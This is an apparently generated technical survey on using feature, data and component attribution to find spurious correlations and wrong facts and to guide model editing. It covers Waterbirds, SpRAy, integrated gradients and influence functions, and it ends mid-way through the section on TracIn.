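# Using attribution to guide model editing: finding and fixing wrong facts and spurious correlations without retraining

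## Attribution, editing and the idea that one can guide the other

Attribution methods score how much a part of the input, a training example or a part of the model itself contributed to a machine-learning model's output. Model editing changes a chosen behaviour of a trained model by altering a small number of its weights, the numbers set during training. Attribution could guide editing by showing where a mistake comes from and therefore what to change. The evidence that this works is mixed, and much depends on the kind of mistake and the kind of edit.

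The two mistakes that get most of the attention are wrong or outdated facts from language models and spurious correlations, which models of all sorts pick up. A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and a label that holds in the training data but not where people will use the model. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) give an example from language in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. In a large set of sentence pairs that crowdworkers wrote, words like "never" tend to go with the label "contradiction", so a model can score well by detecting the word and ignoring the rest. The feature in such a link (here, the word "never") is the cue.

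Retraining can in principle fix either kind of mistake, but it requires reviewing the data and then paying for a training run. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, give these two requirements as their reason for editing instead.

### The parts of a network

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of steps called layers. A typical layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights and applies a simple non-linear function to the result. The weights stay the same for every input, but the intermediate results, called activations, change. In many image classifiers, the weights of a layer are arranged in small grids called convolution filters, and the network slides each filter across the image to produce a map of where some pattern occurs.

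Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each one. That running list is the residual stream. Every layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, so for token $i$ at layer $l$

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $h$ is the stream, $a$ is what the attention heads add and $m$ is what the MLP layer adds.

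Attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes a weighted average over that token and the ones before it, transforms the average, and adds it to the stream. Each layer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own weights.

An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer processes each token separately. One weight matrix expands the token's list of numbers, a non-linear function suppresses some of the entries, and a second matrix maps the result back to the list's original size. Much of the work on editing facts targets that second matrix because Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) found evidence in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* that MLP layers in the middle of a GPT model retrieve facts about the sentence's subject.

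Because the stream is a running sum, one can describe what a single head or MLP layer contributed to it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat this as one of the main reasons transformers suit such analysis. However, later layers take the whole stream as their input, so removing one contribution also changes everything the network computes afterwards. Newer mixture-of-experts designs such as DeepSeek-V3 complicate the analysis further, because each token passes through only a few of many parallel MLPs and "the MLP at layer 20" no longer refers to a single component.

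A component is a part of a model that researchers can change separately. They choose how finely to divide the model. In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) treat each convolution filter as a component in one image classifier and each row of a weight matrix as a component in another.

### Three kinds of attribution

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines three kinds of attribution for the same output $f(x)$ of a model $f$ on an input $x$. Feature attribution gives a score $\phi_i(x)$ to each part of the input, such as a pixel or a word. Data attribution gives a score $\psi_j(x)$ to each training example. Component attribution gives a score $\gamma_k(x)$ to each component of the model.

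Shah and colleagues count 22,720 convolution filters in ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, so component attribution that scores each filter produces 22,720 scores for every image. Data attribution produces one score per training image, so if the network was trained on 4,795 images, it produces 4,795 scores for the same image.

Separate research communities developed the three kinds of attribution largely independently. Zhang and colleagues make a strong case that the methods nevertheless rely on the same few techniques.

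The simplest attribution method is perturbation, which changes one thing and measures how much the output changes. One can cover a patch of the image with a grey square, leave one example out of the training set and retrain, or ablate a component, usually by setting its weights or activations to zero. All three can underrate things that are redundant. If two filters both carry the background of a photograph and either one is enough for the prediction, ablating one alone changes almost nothing, so both get a score near zero. The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, deals with this by averaging a thing's effect over every possible subset of the others, but $n$ things have $2^n$ subsets, so in practice one has to sample.

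Using gradients takes less computation than testing each change separately. A gradient gives the slope of the output with respect to some quantity, so a single backward pass through the network estimates the effect of many small changes at once. The quantity is each pixel or word when attributing to features, and each activation when attributing to components. Data attribution needs another step because training examples are not in the network when it runs. It compares the gradient of the loss (the error that training reduces) on a training example with the gradient of the loss on the test input. If the two gradients point the same way, a training step on that example also reduces the error on the test input.

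Linear approximation makes the family resemblance plainest. Switch a random selection of things off, record the output, repeat many times, and fit

$$f(x) \approx b + \sum_i w_i s_i$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if thing $i$ was on and 0 if it was off. The fitted weight $w_i$ is the score. If the things are patches of an image, this is roughly LIME, a feature-attribution method. With training examples in place of patches it is a datamodel, and with components it is COAR, the method of Shah and colleagues. Nobody thinks a deep network really is a sum of independent parts. Shah and colleagues say as much, and then show that the approximation predicts the effect of ablations it has not seen rather well.

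| Technique | Feature attribution | Data attribution | Component attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Cover part of the input (occlusion) | Leave one example out and retrain | Restore one activation in a corrupted run (causal tracing) |
| Gradients | Slope of the output for each pixel (saliency map) | Compare training and test gradients (influence functions, TracIn) | Slope for each activation, times its change (attribution patching) |
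| Linear approximation | LIME | Datamodels, TRAK | COAR |

Methods that share techniques also share faults. The faults Zhang and colleagues list are heavy computation, scores that vary with the random seed, and the lack of any ground truth to check the scores against.

### What counts as an edit, and what counts as a good one

Yang and colleagues describe model editing as changing one of a model's learned prediction rules while preserving the others. For facts, *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) defines an edit more formally by its input, the output the model currently prefers, and the output the editor wants instead. For example, GPT correctly places the Space Needle in Seattle, and Meng and colleagues edit it to answer Paris. They chose a false answer because the edit would look more effective than it was if the model already leaned towards the target.

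"Without retraining" covers three rather different operations:

- Ablation. The editor sets the weights of chosen components to zero and optimises nothing.
- A closed-form weight change. The editor computes the new weights from a formula. The usual case is a rank-one edit, which adds the outer product of two vectors to a weight matrix so that one chosen input to the layer gives a new output.
- A brief optimisation. The editor runs a few steps of gradient descent on a small part of the network, perhaps one layer, and freezes the rest.

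The line between editing and training is not sharp. Meng and colleagues insert their fact with a formula, but they first run a short optimisation to find the vector that the formula should write in. This optimisation does not change the weights. Fine-tuning one layer on a handful of examples is training in the ordinary sense, but it counts as editing here because the editor does not go through the training set again and most of the weights stay fixed.

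Editing without retraining can still take a lot of computation. Shah and colleagues edit image classifiers by ablation alone, but to get the attribution scores for an ImageNet ResNet-50, they first ran the network under 100,000 random ablations. They also warn that ablating a component does not really remove it, because the rest of the network still computes with a zero where it used to receive another value. This can push activations outside the range produced in training.

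An edit has three aims. The model should give the new output for the input in question. The edit should carry over to rephrasings, so that a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris still does so when the question is reworded. It should also leave unrelated outputs unchanged, so that the model still places Pike Place Market in Seattle. Papers use different names for these aims (reliability, efficacy or success for the first; generality or paraphrase for the second; locality or specificity for the third), but the aims have been stable for years, and *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) still uses them as its standard measures.

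Papers measure locality in different ways, so their scores can't be compared directly. *HoReN* (2026) measures the share of output tokens on unrelated prompts that the edit leaves unchanged, so an edit that changes none of them scores 100% even if the model's original answers were wrong. In one of their tests, Meng and colleagues instead measure whether the edited model gets an unrelated fact right. The unedited GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) does so 24.2% of the time. A score of 24% on this test therefore indicates no visible damage, but under the *HoReN* definition it would mean the edit had changed about three quarters of the output tokens on unrelated prompts.

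### Waterbirds

The standard test case for spurious correlations in images is Waterbirds, which Sagawa and colleagues built for their 2019 paper. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The classifier has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and puffins, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each type appear on the matching background, so a classifier can label most of them correctly by using the background instead of the bird.

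Label and background together define four groups. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the number of images in each, and *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) gives the same training counts. These training counts add up to the 4,795 images that Sagawa and colleagues report.

| Group | Training images | Share | Test images | Classifier that uses only the background |
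|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 | 100% right |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 | 0% right |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 | 0% right |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 | 100% right |

The last column describes an imaginary classifier that predicts "waterbird" whenever it detects water and has no information about the bird. It gets 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right, an average accuracy of 95.0%. Its worst-group accuracy, meaning its lowest accuracy on any group, is 0%.

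On the test set, where each type of bird appears equally often on land and on water, the same background-only classifier gets exactly half the images right. But when Sagawa and colleagues report an average, they weight the four test accuracies by each group's share of the training data. This puts the classifier back at 95.0% and hides its reliance on the background. Anyone comparing average accuracies on Waterbirds has to check which convention a paper follows.

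Real classifiers fall somewhere between this extreme and a sound one. The ResNet-50 that Sagawa and colleagues trained in the ordinary way reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on its worst group. It classified every training image correctly, so its training accuracy did not reveal the problem. When they stopped training after a single pass through the data, the network scored 93.8% on average and 6.7% on the worst group, which is not far from having no information about the bird. They also trained networks to minimise the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss, and with the same early stopping this raised worst-group accuracy to 86.0%. That method needs a group label for every training image and a full training run, and it is a reasonable benchmark for any edit meant to achieve the same result with fewer labels or less training.

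Waterbirds is useful for testing this idea because the spurious cue is known in advance, so one can check whether an attribution method finds it and whether an edit removes it. A Waterbirds classifier doesn't need editing, since retraining on fewer than 5,000 images takes little compute. Some of the labels are wrong, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) also reports results on a version with corrected labels.

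The three aims of an edit also apply to the classifier. A good edit corrects its prediction for the gull on a forest background that prompted the edit, corrects its predictions for other birds on mismatched backgrounds, and preserves its accuracy for birds on matching backgrounds.

### The claim that attribution should guide the edit

Zhang and colleagues treat editing as a downstream task of attribution. In their account, feature attribution finds the spurious correlation to correct, data attribution selects examples for an efficient edit, and component attribution locates the part of the network to change.

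For Waterbirds, a saliency map of a misclassified gull might highlight the trees rather than the bird, which suggests that the network is relying on the background. Data attribution then ranks the training images by their influence on that prediction. The editor picks a few from near the top, perhaps landbirds on forest backgrounds that pushed the network towards "landbird", along with some of the 56 waterbirds on land that pushed it towards "waterbird". Component attribution scores the filters, and the editor ablates or rewrites those through which the background affects the prediction.

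Zhang and colleagues' position paper does not test this idea with an editing experiment. Its worked example is about making a language model more truthful through steering, a related technique that adds a vector to the activations while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged. Earlier work by Zou and colleagues had derived the steering vector from randomly sampled question-and-answer pairs, found the layer by trial and error, and steered at the last token by default. Zhang and colleagues suggest using data attribution to choose the pairs, component attribution to choose the layer, and feature attribution to choose the token. They acknowledge that the original choices may have been fine, and that steering at the last token might still be best.

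Other researchers have since combined the kinds of attribution. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces components such as attention heads back to the training examples that shaped them, and *ExPLAIND* combines components, data and the course of training in one framework. Both make the unified view look more workable, but neither by itself makes editing easier, because shared techniques are not enough to show that attribution can guide editing. For example, one can fit the same regression to image patches and to filters, but that is no reason to expect the highest-scoring filter to be the best one to change.

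The size of that gap depends on the edit. If the edit is an ablation, a COAR component score directly estimates its effect, though perhaps inaccurately, because Shah and colleagues compute the score from ablations. A rank-one edit, by contrast, writes something new into a layer, and a score for how much the layer matters now doesn't directly measure how well the layer will take the change. Barez and colleagues point out more generally that identifying a mechanism, even with causal evidence, does not guarantee control over the behaviour. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Hase and colleagues on cases where component attribution alone is not enough to guide an edit, and they take it as a reason to bring in the other two kinds of attribution. That work could equally be a reason to doubt that location matters much.

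## Finding the spurious cue from the input

People have to notice that a model uses a spurious cue before they can edit it out. Unlike Waterbirds, an ordinary dataset doesn't come with a known cue, and if the test set shares the training set's correlation, accuracy looks fine whether or not the model uses the cue. Feature attribution, the obvious tool for finding the cue, is much better at confirming one that people already suspect than at revealing one they don't.

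### Occlusion and integrated gradients

Zeiler and Fergus introduced occlusion in 2014. The method covers each region of an image in turn with a grey square and measures how far the score for the predicted class falls. The results form a heatmap. *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models for Skin Cancer* points out that the network never saw grey squares in training. Part of the drop in score may therefore be a reaction to the square itself. Blurring the region instead has the same problem if the training images contained no blur.

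Integrated gradients, a 2017 method by Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, doesn't remove anything. It starts from a baseline input $\bar{x}$, often an all-black image, moves in a straight line to the real input $x$, and accumulates the gradient on the way. The score of feature $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - \bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(\bar{x} + \alpha(x - \bar{x})\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

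These scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on the baseline, a property called completeness.

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(\bar{x})$$

For example, suppose a classifier's "waterbird" score depends on just two features, the bird $b$ and the water behind it $w$, each 0 when absent and 1 when present:

$$f(b, w) = b + 3w - bw$$

The bird alone scores 1 and the water alone scores 3. Together they also score 3, because the bird adds nothing once the water is there.

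Occlusion starts from the full image, which scores $f(1,1) = 3$. Hiding the bird leaves the score at 3, so the bird's attribution is 0. Hiding the water lowers the score to 1, so the water's attribution is 2. The attributions add up to 2, although the full image scores 3 more than a blank one.

Integrated gradients, starting from the blank image, sets $b = w = \alpha$ along the path. The gradients there are $1 - \alpha$ for the bird and $3 - \alpha$ for the water, so

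$$\mathrm{IG}_b = \int_0^1 (1-\alpha)\,d\alpha = 0.5 \qquad \mathrm{IG}_w = \int_0^1 (3-\alpha)\,d\alpha = 2.5$$

and the total is 3, as completeness requires. Both methods rank the water first, but they disagree about whether the bird matters at all.

The scores also depend on the baseline. If the baseline is the same bird with no water, $(1, 0)$, only $w$ changes along the path, and the water gets a score of 2 instead of 2.5. Yang and colleagues run the path from a corrupted image to its clean counterpart, so that the scores account for exactly what the cleaning changed. They apply this to a network's layers, as described later. An all-black baseline gives every black pixel a score of zero, since $x_i - \bar{x}_i = 0$, so it can miss a dark cue.

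Completeness guarantees only that the scores add up to the right total. Someone who knows the subject has to judge whether the water is legitimate evidence, because the scores don't show this.

### Clustering heatmaps over a dataset

A heatmap explains one prediction, and many images don't contain the cue. Someone who checks twenty heatmaps and finds all of them sensible hasn't ruled out much. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, therefore clustered the heatmaps of whole datasets, a procedure they named spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to signals unrelated to the sums.)

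Their heatmaps come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which takes the network's output and divides it backwards, layer by layer, among the neurons that produced it. Neuron $i$ receives

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j$$

where $z_{ij}$ is what neuron $i$ contributed to neuron $j$ in the next layer. The pixel scores add up to the output $f(x)$, which is close to completeness but without a baseline.

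SpRAy shrinks the heatmaps to a common size and links each one to those most similar to it, forming a graph. The eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix derived from the graph, indicate how many separate groups there are. Four groups with no links between them would give exactly four zero eigenvalues. In practice, one looks for a few small eigenvalues followed by a jump. A person then inspects images from each group.

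Lapuschkin and colleagues tried this on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs, with an older kind of classifier that works on summary statistics of image patches (Fisher vectors). The "horse" heatmaps fell into four clusters. The classifier responded to a horse and rider in one cluster, to wooden hurdles and other riding equipment in another, and to a source tag in the corner of the picture in the remaining two, one for portrait photographs and one for landscape. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag.

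The researchers had already seen the horse tag on individual heatmaps, so the aeroplane class is better evidence for the method. For that class, SpRAy revealed that a deep network was using the padding at the image borders, added only to make the inputs square. This padding was mostly plain blue for aeroplanes. The researchers had inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand and missed the network's use of padding.

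*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) scaled the method up by projecting the clusters onto a two-dimensional plot for people to examine. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, relied on such plots because automatic clustering almost never gave usable results. Most of their datasets had 1,000 training and validation images in total, with only 10 in the smallest groups. They used SpRAy to label every image by its cue. When the cue was the brightness of a plain background, at least 81% of the labels in every group were correct. When the cue was gender in a hair-colour task, they got no usable labels. When the cue was a watermark whose opacity correlated with smiling, SpRAy put 30 non-smiling faces in the bold-watermark group, but only 20% of them belonged there.

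These are harsh conditions, and labelling every image is much harder than noticing that a cluster of horse pictures shares a tag. In some of the failures, SpRAy may even have found a different spurious cue. On tissue slides from two hospitals, Delzer and Bender were looking for a colour cast, but SpRAy grouped the images by a black bar that covered part of some slides. The bar appeared in only one class, so the network may well have been using it. They are more worried about having known the cue while tuning SpRAy, and they doubt that someone without that knowledge could have got the same results.

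### Paired inputs

When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out of horse pictures, the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" score clearly fell, but the score from a deep network trained for the same task hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

This is a paired-input test. The two inputs differ only in the suspected cue, and the difference in output,

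$$f(x_{\text{with cue}}) - f(x_{\text{without cue}})$$

is the effect of the cue on that input. It is stronger evidence than a heatmap because it measures what the cue does instead of dividing up a score. For Waterbirds, one would paste the same gull onto an ocean and onto a forest.

Lapuschkin and colleagues tested a suspected cue both by removing it and by adding it. Doing both is worthwhile because removing a redundant cue can have no visible effect. In the two-feature example, removing the bird from the full image changes nothing, but adding it to a blank image raises the score by 1.

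Making the pairs is often the hard part. Pasting in a tag is easy, but it is difficult to change only the gender of a face, and clumsy editing introduces artefacts of its own. Counterfactual explainers automate the editing and don't require anyone to name the cue first. They make the smallest change they can to an image that changes the classifier's prediction, and a person then looks at what changed. In one of Delzer and Bender's examples, the explainer changed a "not smiling" prediction to "smiling" by making the watermark bolder, without changing the mouth.

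Noise too faint to see can also flip a classifier's prediction, so these tools use a generative model to keep the altered image realistic. Someone also has to judge whether the true class has changed. Delzer and Bender used a second classifier, trained on balanced data, as a stand-in for a human expert.

### Suspected and unsuspected cues

In most demonstrations, attribution finds a cue that the researchers already had in mind. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines the case where the user doesn't know what to look for.

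They used hand X-rays (predicting bone age), knee X-rays (grading arthritis) and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each dataset, they added a cue that went with a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To test each trained model, they took images that lacked the cue and that the model didn't assign to the cue's class, added the cue, and measured the share that switched to that class. They call this share the spurious score. A model scoring above 0.85 counted as relying on the cue, while a "normal" model had to score below 0.1 for every cue and class.

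With both kinds of model in hand, they could compare heatmaps using a standard measure of image similarity. They read 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. These are the bone-age results for four gradient-based methods:

| Cue | Heatmaps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | Cue-reliant model on tagged images, against an ideal map of the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
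| Tag | Cue-reliant against normal model, both on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag | Normal model on tagged images, against an ideal map of the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur | Cue-reliant model on blurred images, against an ideal map of the blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

If the user looks at tagged images, the heatmaps highlight the tag (first row). None of the methods found the blur (last row), which shows how much this success depends on the cue being a visible object. The most damaging result is that the normal model's heatmaps highlighted the tag almost as strongly as those of the model that relied on it, even though the normal model's predictions hardly depended on the tag (third row).

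Guided backprop, which blocks negative gradients during backpropagation, did best in the first row and worst in the third. This may be because methods of this type are largely insensitive to the weights in a network's higher layers, as earlier work cited by Adebayo and colleagues found. Their maps may therefore reflect the image more than the model.

The second row covers the case where the user doesn't suspect a spurious cue and sees only untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps would not alert the user. That is convincing for guided backprop, where the two models' maps look much the same. For the other three methods, similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 is weak on their own scale, so the maps did differ. But a real user has only one model and can't make this comparison. The similarity scores are also hard to interpret without knowing how alike the maps of two normal models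 are.

They also tested TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class is to a concept that the user supplies as a set of example images. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the user supplied them as concepts, but it missed the blur. It gave no false positives on normal models. If the user tested only anatomical concepts, such as the wrist, the scores did not reveal the cue. Ranking training images by influence likewise helped only when the user started from a test image containing the cue.

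Finally, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. Participants who weren't warned about possible cues gave the cue-reliant model a median rating of 3 with any of the explanations and 4 without one. So the explanations made people a little more cautious, but 3 is only the middle of the scale. Among participants who were warned, only those using TCAV gave it a lower median rating, 2.

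*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general verdict, arguing that some explanations may reveal unknown cues. It proposes a single measure for all types of explanation, whereas Adebayo and colleagues used image similarity for heatmaps and statistical tests for the rest. The weak similarities in the second row are consistent with this view, because the maps may contain information about the cue that people looking at them can't pick out.

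### Detection without labels for the cue

Later methods rely less on people inspecting heatmaps. *FACTS* (2023) first amplifies the correlation so that the model depends more on the cue, then clusters the images to find groups where the correlation does not hold. It assumes that no image contains more than one spurious attribute.

Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, analyze a trained model without changing its weights. They need a held-out set of images with ordinary class labels, but no labels for the spurious cue. For each class, they take the images that the model assigns to it, cut them into patches, and record the activations just before the final classification layer. They then break these activations into a small number of non-negative patterns, or concepts (ten per class for Waterbirds). One concept might respond to feathers and another to waves.

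The cue-finding step uses the model's mistakes. A waterbird that the model misses is still a waterbird, so it probably has the bird features already, and what the model lacked was more likely water. Conversely, a landbird that the model mistakes for a waterbird probably has water behind it. So for each mistake, Vitry and colleagues shift the activations $a$ in the direction that reduces the loss,

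$$a' = a - d\,\nabla_a L$$

and check which concepts switch on or off. The score of concept $k$ is

$$S_k = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(E_k^{\text{FN}} + E_k^{\text{FP}}\right)$$

where $E_k^{\text{FN}}$ is the net share of missed examples in which the shift switches the concept on, and $E_k^{\text{FP}}$ the net share of false positives in which it switches the concept off. If the waves concept came on in 70% of missed waterbirds and went off in 60% of false ones, it would score 0.65. Anything above 0.55 counts as a suspected cue.

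The argument is weaker for waterbirds that are hard to recognise because they are small or half hidden, since the correction should then activate bird features too. The method therefore depends on the cue explaining most of the mistakes. It also needs enough mistakes, as well as images that contain the cue.

The method works well on Waterbirds. It flagged an average of 4.3 concepts per model, and an automatic tool labelled typical ones with words like "bamboo", "wave" and "sea". The flagged concepts had a mean correlation of 0.39 with the background label, compared with 0.15 for the others. Suppressing them while the model ran raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8%, whereas suppressing the same number of random concepts gave 43.7%. Retraining with group labels still gives much higher worst-group accuracy.

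The results are harder to interpret on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces where the task is to recognise blond hair and the spurious cue is gender. The correlation with gender was 0.16 for flagged concepts and 0.12 for the rest. Many flagged concepts concerned hair, apparently its length and shape. Suppressing the flagged concepts raised worst-group accuracy from 43.4% to 53.8%, but suppressing randomly chosen ones gave an average of 45.4% with a standard error of 17.9 points, so the advantage over random choice is uncertain. Vitry and colleagues suggest that gender is spread over the whole face and that small patches capture only parts of it.

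On Colored MNIST, where each handwritten digit usually comes in its own colour, the flagged concepts matched the colours, but suppressing them lowered worst-group accuracy in some configurations. The same concepts may encode both a digit's colour and its shape, so removing the colour also damages the shape. The method did not flag grey, the colour that went with the digit nine, in any run. If the model treats a cue as the default, there may be no concept for the method to find.

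This approach is more practical for editing than methods such as LADDER (2025), which sort images into groups where the model fails, because it produces a direction in the model's activations that one can suppress immediately.

### Choosing a method and recognising a false alarm

If the cue is known, paired inputs are the best test, and heatmaps add little. When pairs are impractical, one can label some images for the cue and compare accuracy across the groups, as is done with Waterbirds.

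Attribution can help someone who suspects a cue but can't make pairs, under two conditions that Adebayo and colleagues set out. The image has to contain the cue, and the heatmap has to explain the class that the cue goes with. TCAV is safer than heatmaps for a visible cue, given its record on false alarms. Neither method helps much with a cue like blur.

When there is no suspected cue, the model's mistakes are a sensible place to start. If there are enough of them, the method of Vitry and colleagues can identify candidate cues. SpRAy or a counterfactual explainer can do so even when the model makes few mistakes. The candidates are hypotheses and still need a paired-input test.

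Attribution can produce convincing false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues' normal models produced heatmaps with a bright patch exactly over a hospital tag, even though adding the tag changed fewer than one in ten of their predictions. A paired-input test would have exposed this false alarm. Vitry and colleagues' method flagged an average of 1.4 to 2.1 concepts in Colored MNIST models that had learned no colour cue, compared with 2.7 to 5.7 in models that had. Suppressing the flagged concepts in the unbiased models lowered average worst-group accuracy from 88.3% to 82.4% or 75.5%, depending on the audit set. No concept in those models scored above 0.7, so a stricter threshold would have avoided these false alarms.

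## Tracing the fault to training examples

A classifier that identifies birds by their background learned to do so from its training images, and a language model that gets a fact wrong may have learned the error from an inaccurate document. Retraining without each example in turn to find the ones responsible would take 4,795 training runs for Waterbirds, so most data attribution methods estimate the effect of removing an example instead. These estimates are often good enough to find the right examples, but they are less reliable for deciding how much the model should change.

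### The influence function

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, took an estimate from robust statistics and made it practical for neural networks. Suppose training has found the weights $\hat\theta$ that minimise $R(\theta)$, the average loss over $n$ examples. Now give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$. The new weights minimise $R(\theta) + \varepsilon L(z,\theta)$, so the gradient of this sum is zero there. Write $\Delta$ for the change in the weights and expand the gradient around $\hat\theta$, where $\nabla R = 0$:

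$$\varepsilon \nabla L(z,\hat\theta) + \left[H + \varepsilon \nabla^2 L(z,\hat\theta)\right]\Delta \approx 0$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian of $R$, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. For a tiny $\varepsilon$ one can drop the second term in the brackets, which leaves $\Delta \approx -\varepsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$. Removing the example means setting $\varepsilon = -1/n$, so

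$$\hat\theta_{-z} - \hat\theta \approx \tfrac{1}{n} H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

The effect on the loss for a test input follows from the chain rule:

$$L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta_{-z}) - L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta) \approx \tfrac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

If this value is positive, removing the example would raise the loss, so the example was helping. Unlike a plain comparison of gradients, the formula includes the inverse Hessian, which enlarges the effect in directions where changing the weights barely raises the loss on the other training examples.

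Computing and inverting the Hessian takes on the order of $np^2 + p^3$ operations for $n$ training examples and $p$ weights. For a network with a million weights, the matrix alone has a trillion entries. Koh and Liang avoid building it by using products of the Hessian with a vector, each of which takes about as much computation as a gradient. They use these products to solve for $H^{-1}\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})$ step by step, then take its dot product with each training gradient. The total computation grows with $np$, as it does for ordinary passes through the training set.

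The derivation assumes that the loss is convex and that training has reached the minimum. Koh and Liang also tested a convolutional network that met neither assumption. The predicted and actual changes in loss still had a correlation of 0.86 over the 100 most influential examples, but this network had only 2,616 weights.

### A high-leverage example

Removing an example is a larger change than the derivation allows for. A fit with a single weight shows how much this can matter. Fitting $y = \theta x$ by least squares to the points (1,1), (1,1) and (2,4) gives a slope of $\sum xy / \sum x^2 = 10/6 \approx 1.67$.

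The loss is half the squared error. The third point lies 0.67 above the fitted line, so its gradient is $-2 \times 0.67 = -1.33$. The factor $\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}$ is $1/\sum x^2 = 1/6$, so the estimated change from removing the point is $-0.22$, which gives a slope of 1.44. The two remaining points lie on a line of slope 1, so refitting without the third point gives a slope of 1.00, a change three times as large as the estimate.

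The error comes from the dropped term. The sum $\sum x^2$ is 6 with the third point and 2 without it, so that point supplied most of the curvature that limited the estimated effect of removing it. Dividing the gradient by 2 instead of 6 gives a change of $-0.67$ and a slope of exactly 1.00. This is a Newton step that uses the Hessian of the remaining points. It is exact here because squared error is quadratic, but only approximate for other losses.

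A point's leverage, $h = x^2/\sum x^2$, is its share of the curvature, which is 2/3 for the third point and 1/6 for each of the others. Multiplying the first-order estimate of the change in slope by $1/(1-h)$ corrects it. The correction hardly matters for one of the (1,1) points, where the uncorrected estimate of the new slope is 1.78 and refitting gives 1.80. All three points miss the original line by 0.67, so sorting them by training loss would not separate them. The influence function ranks the third point first, but estimates its effect as twice that of either other point, when the actual effect is five times as large.

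An example has high leverage when few other examples constrain the model in the same direction. The 56 waterbirds on land are probably like this, so the influence function is likely to underestimate the influence of the examples that matter most for a spurious correlation.

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, found the same pattern in real data. They trained logistic regression on features from images, emails and sound recordings, removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples, and refitted. The standard influence function typically underestimated the effect, while the version with the leverage correction came close to the actual effect. The gap narrowed with strong regularisation or with many more examples than features. The correction adds almost no computation in convex models like these, but a deep network has no equally simple formula for leverage.

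Adding up scores to estimate the effect of removing a group of examples introduces another error. Removing both copies of (1,1) raises the slope by 0.33, but their two corrected scores add up to only 0.27, because each score is computed with the other copy still in the data. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) adds second-order terms to address this.

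### TracIn

TracIn avoids the Hessian by asking something slightly different: how much did the test loss fall when training used this example? Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, start from a single training step of size $\eta$. A step on example $z$ changes the weights by $-\eta\nabla L(z)$, which reduces the loss on a test example $z'$ by roughly $\eta\,\nabla L(z)\cdot\nabla L(z')$. Adding this up over every step would mean replaying the whole of training, so they use saved checkpoints:

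$$\text{TracIn}(z,z') = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\, \nabla L(z,\theta_i)\cdot\nabla L(z',\theta_i)$$

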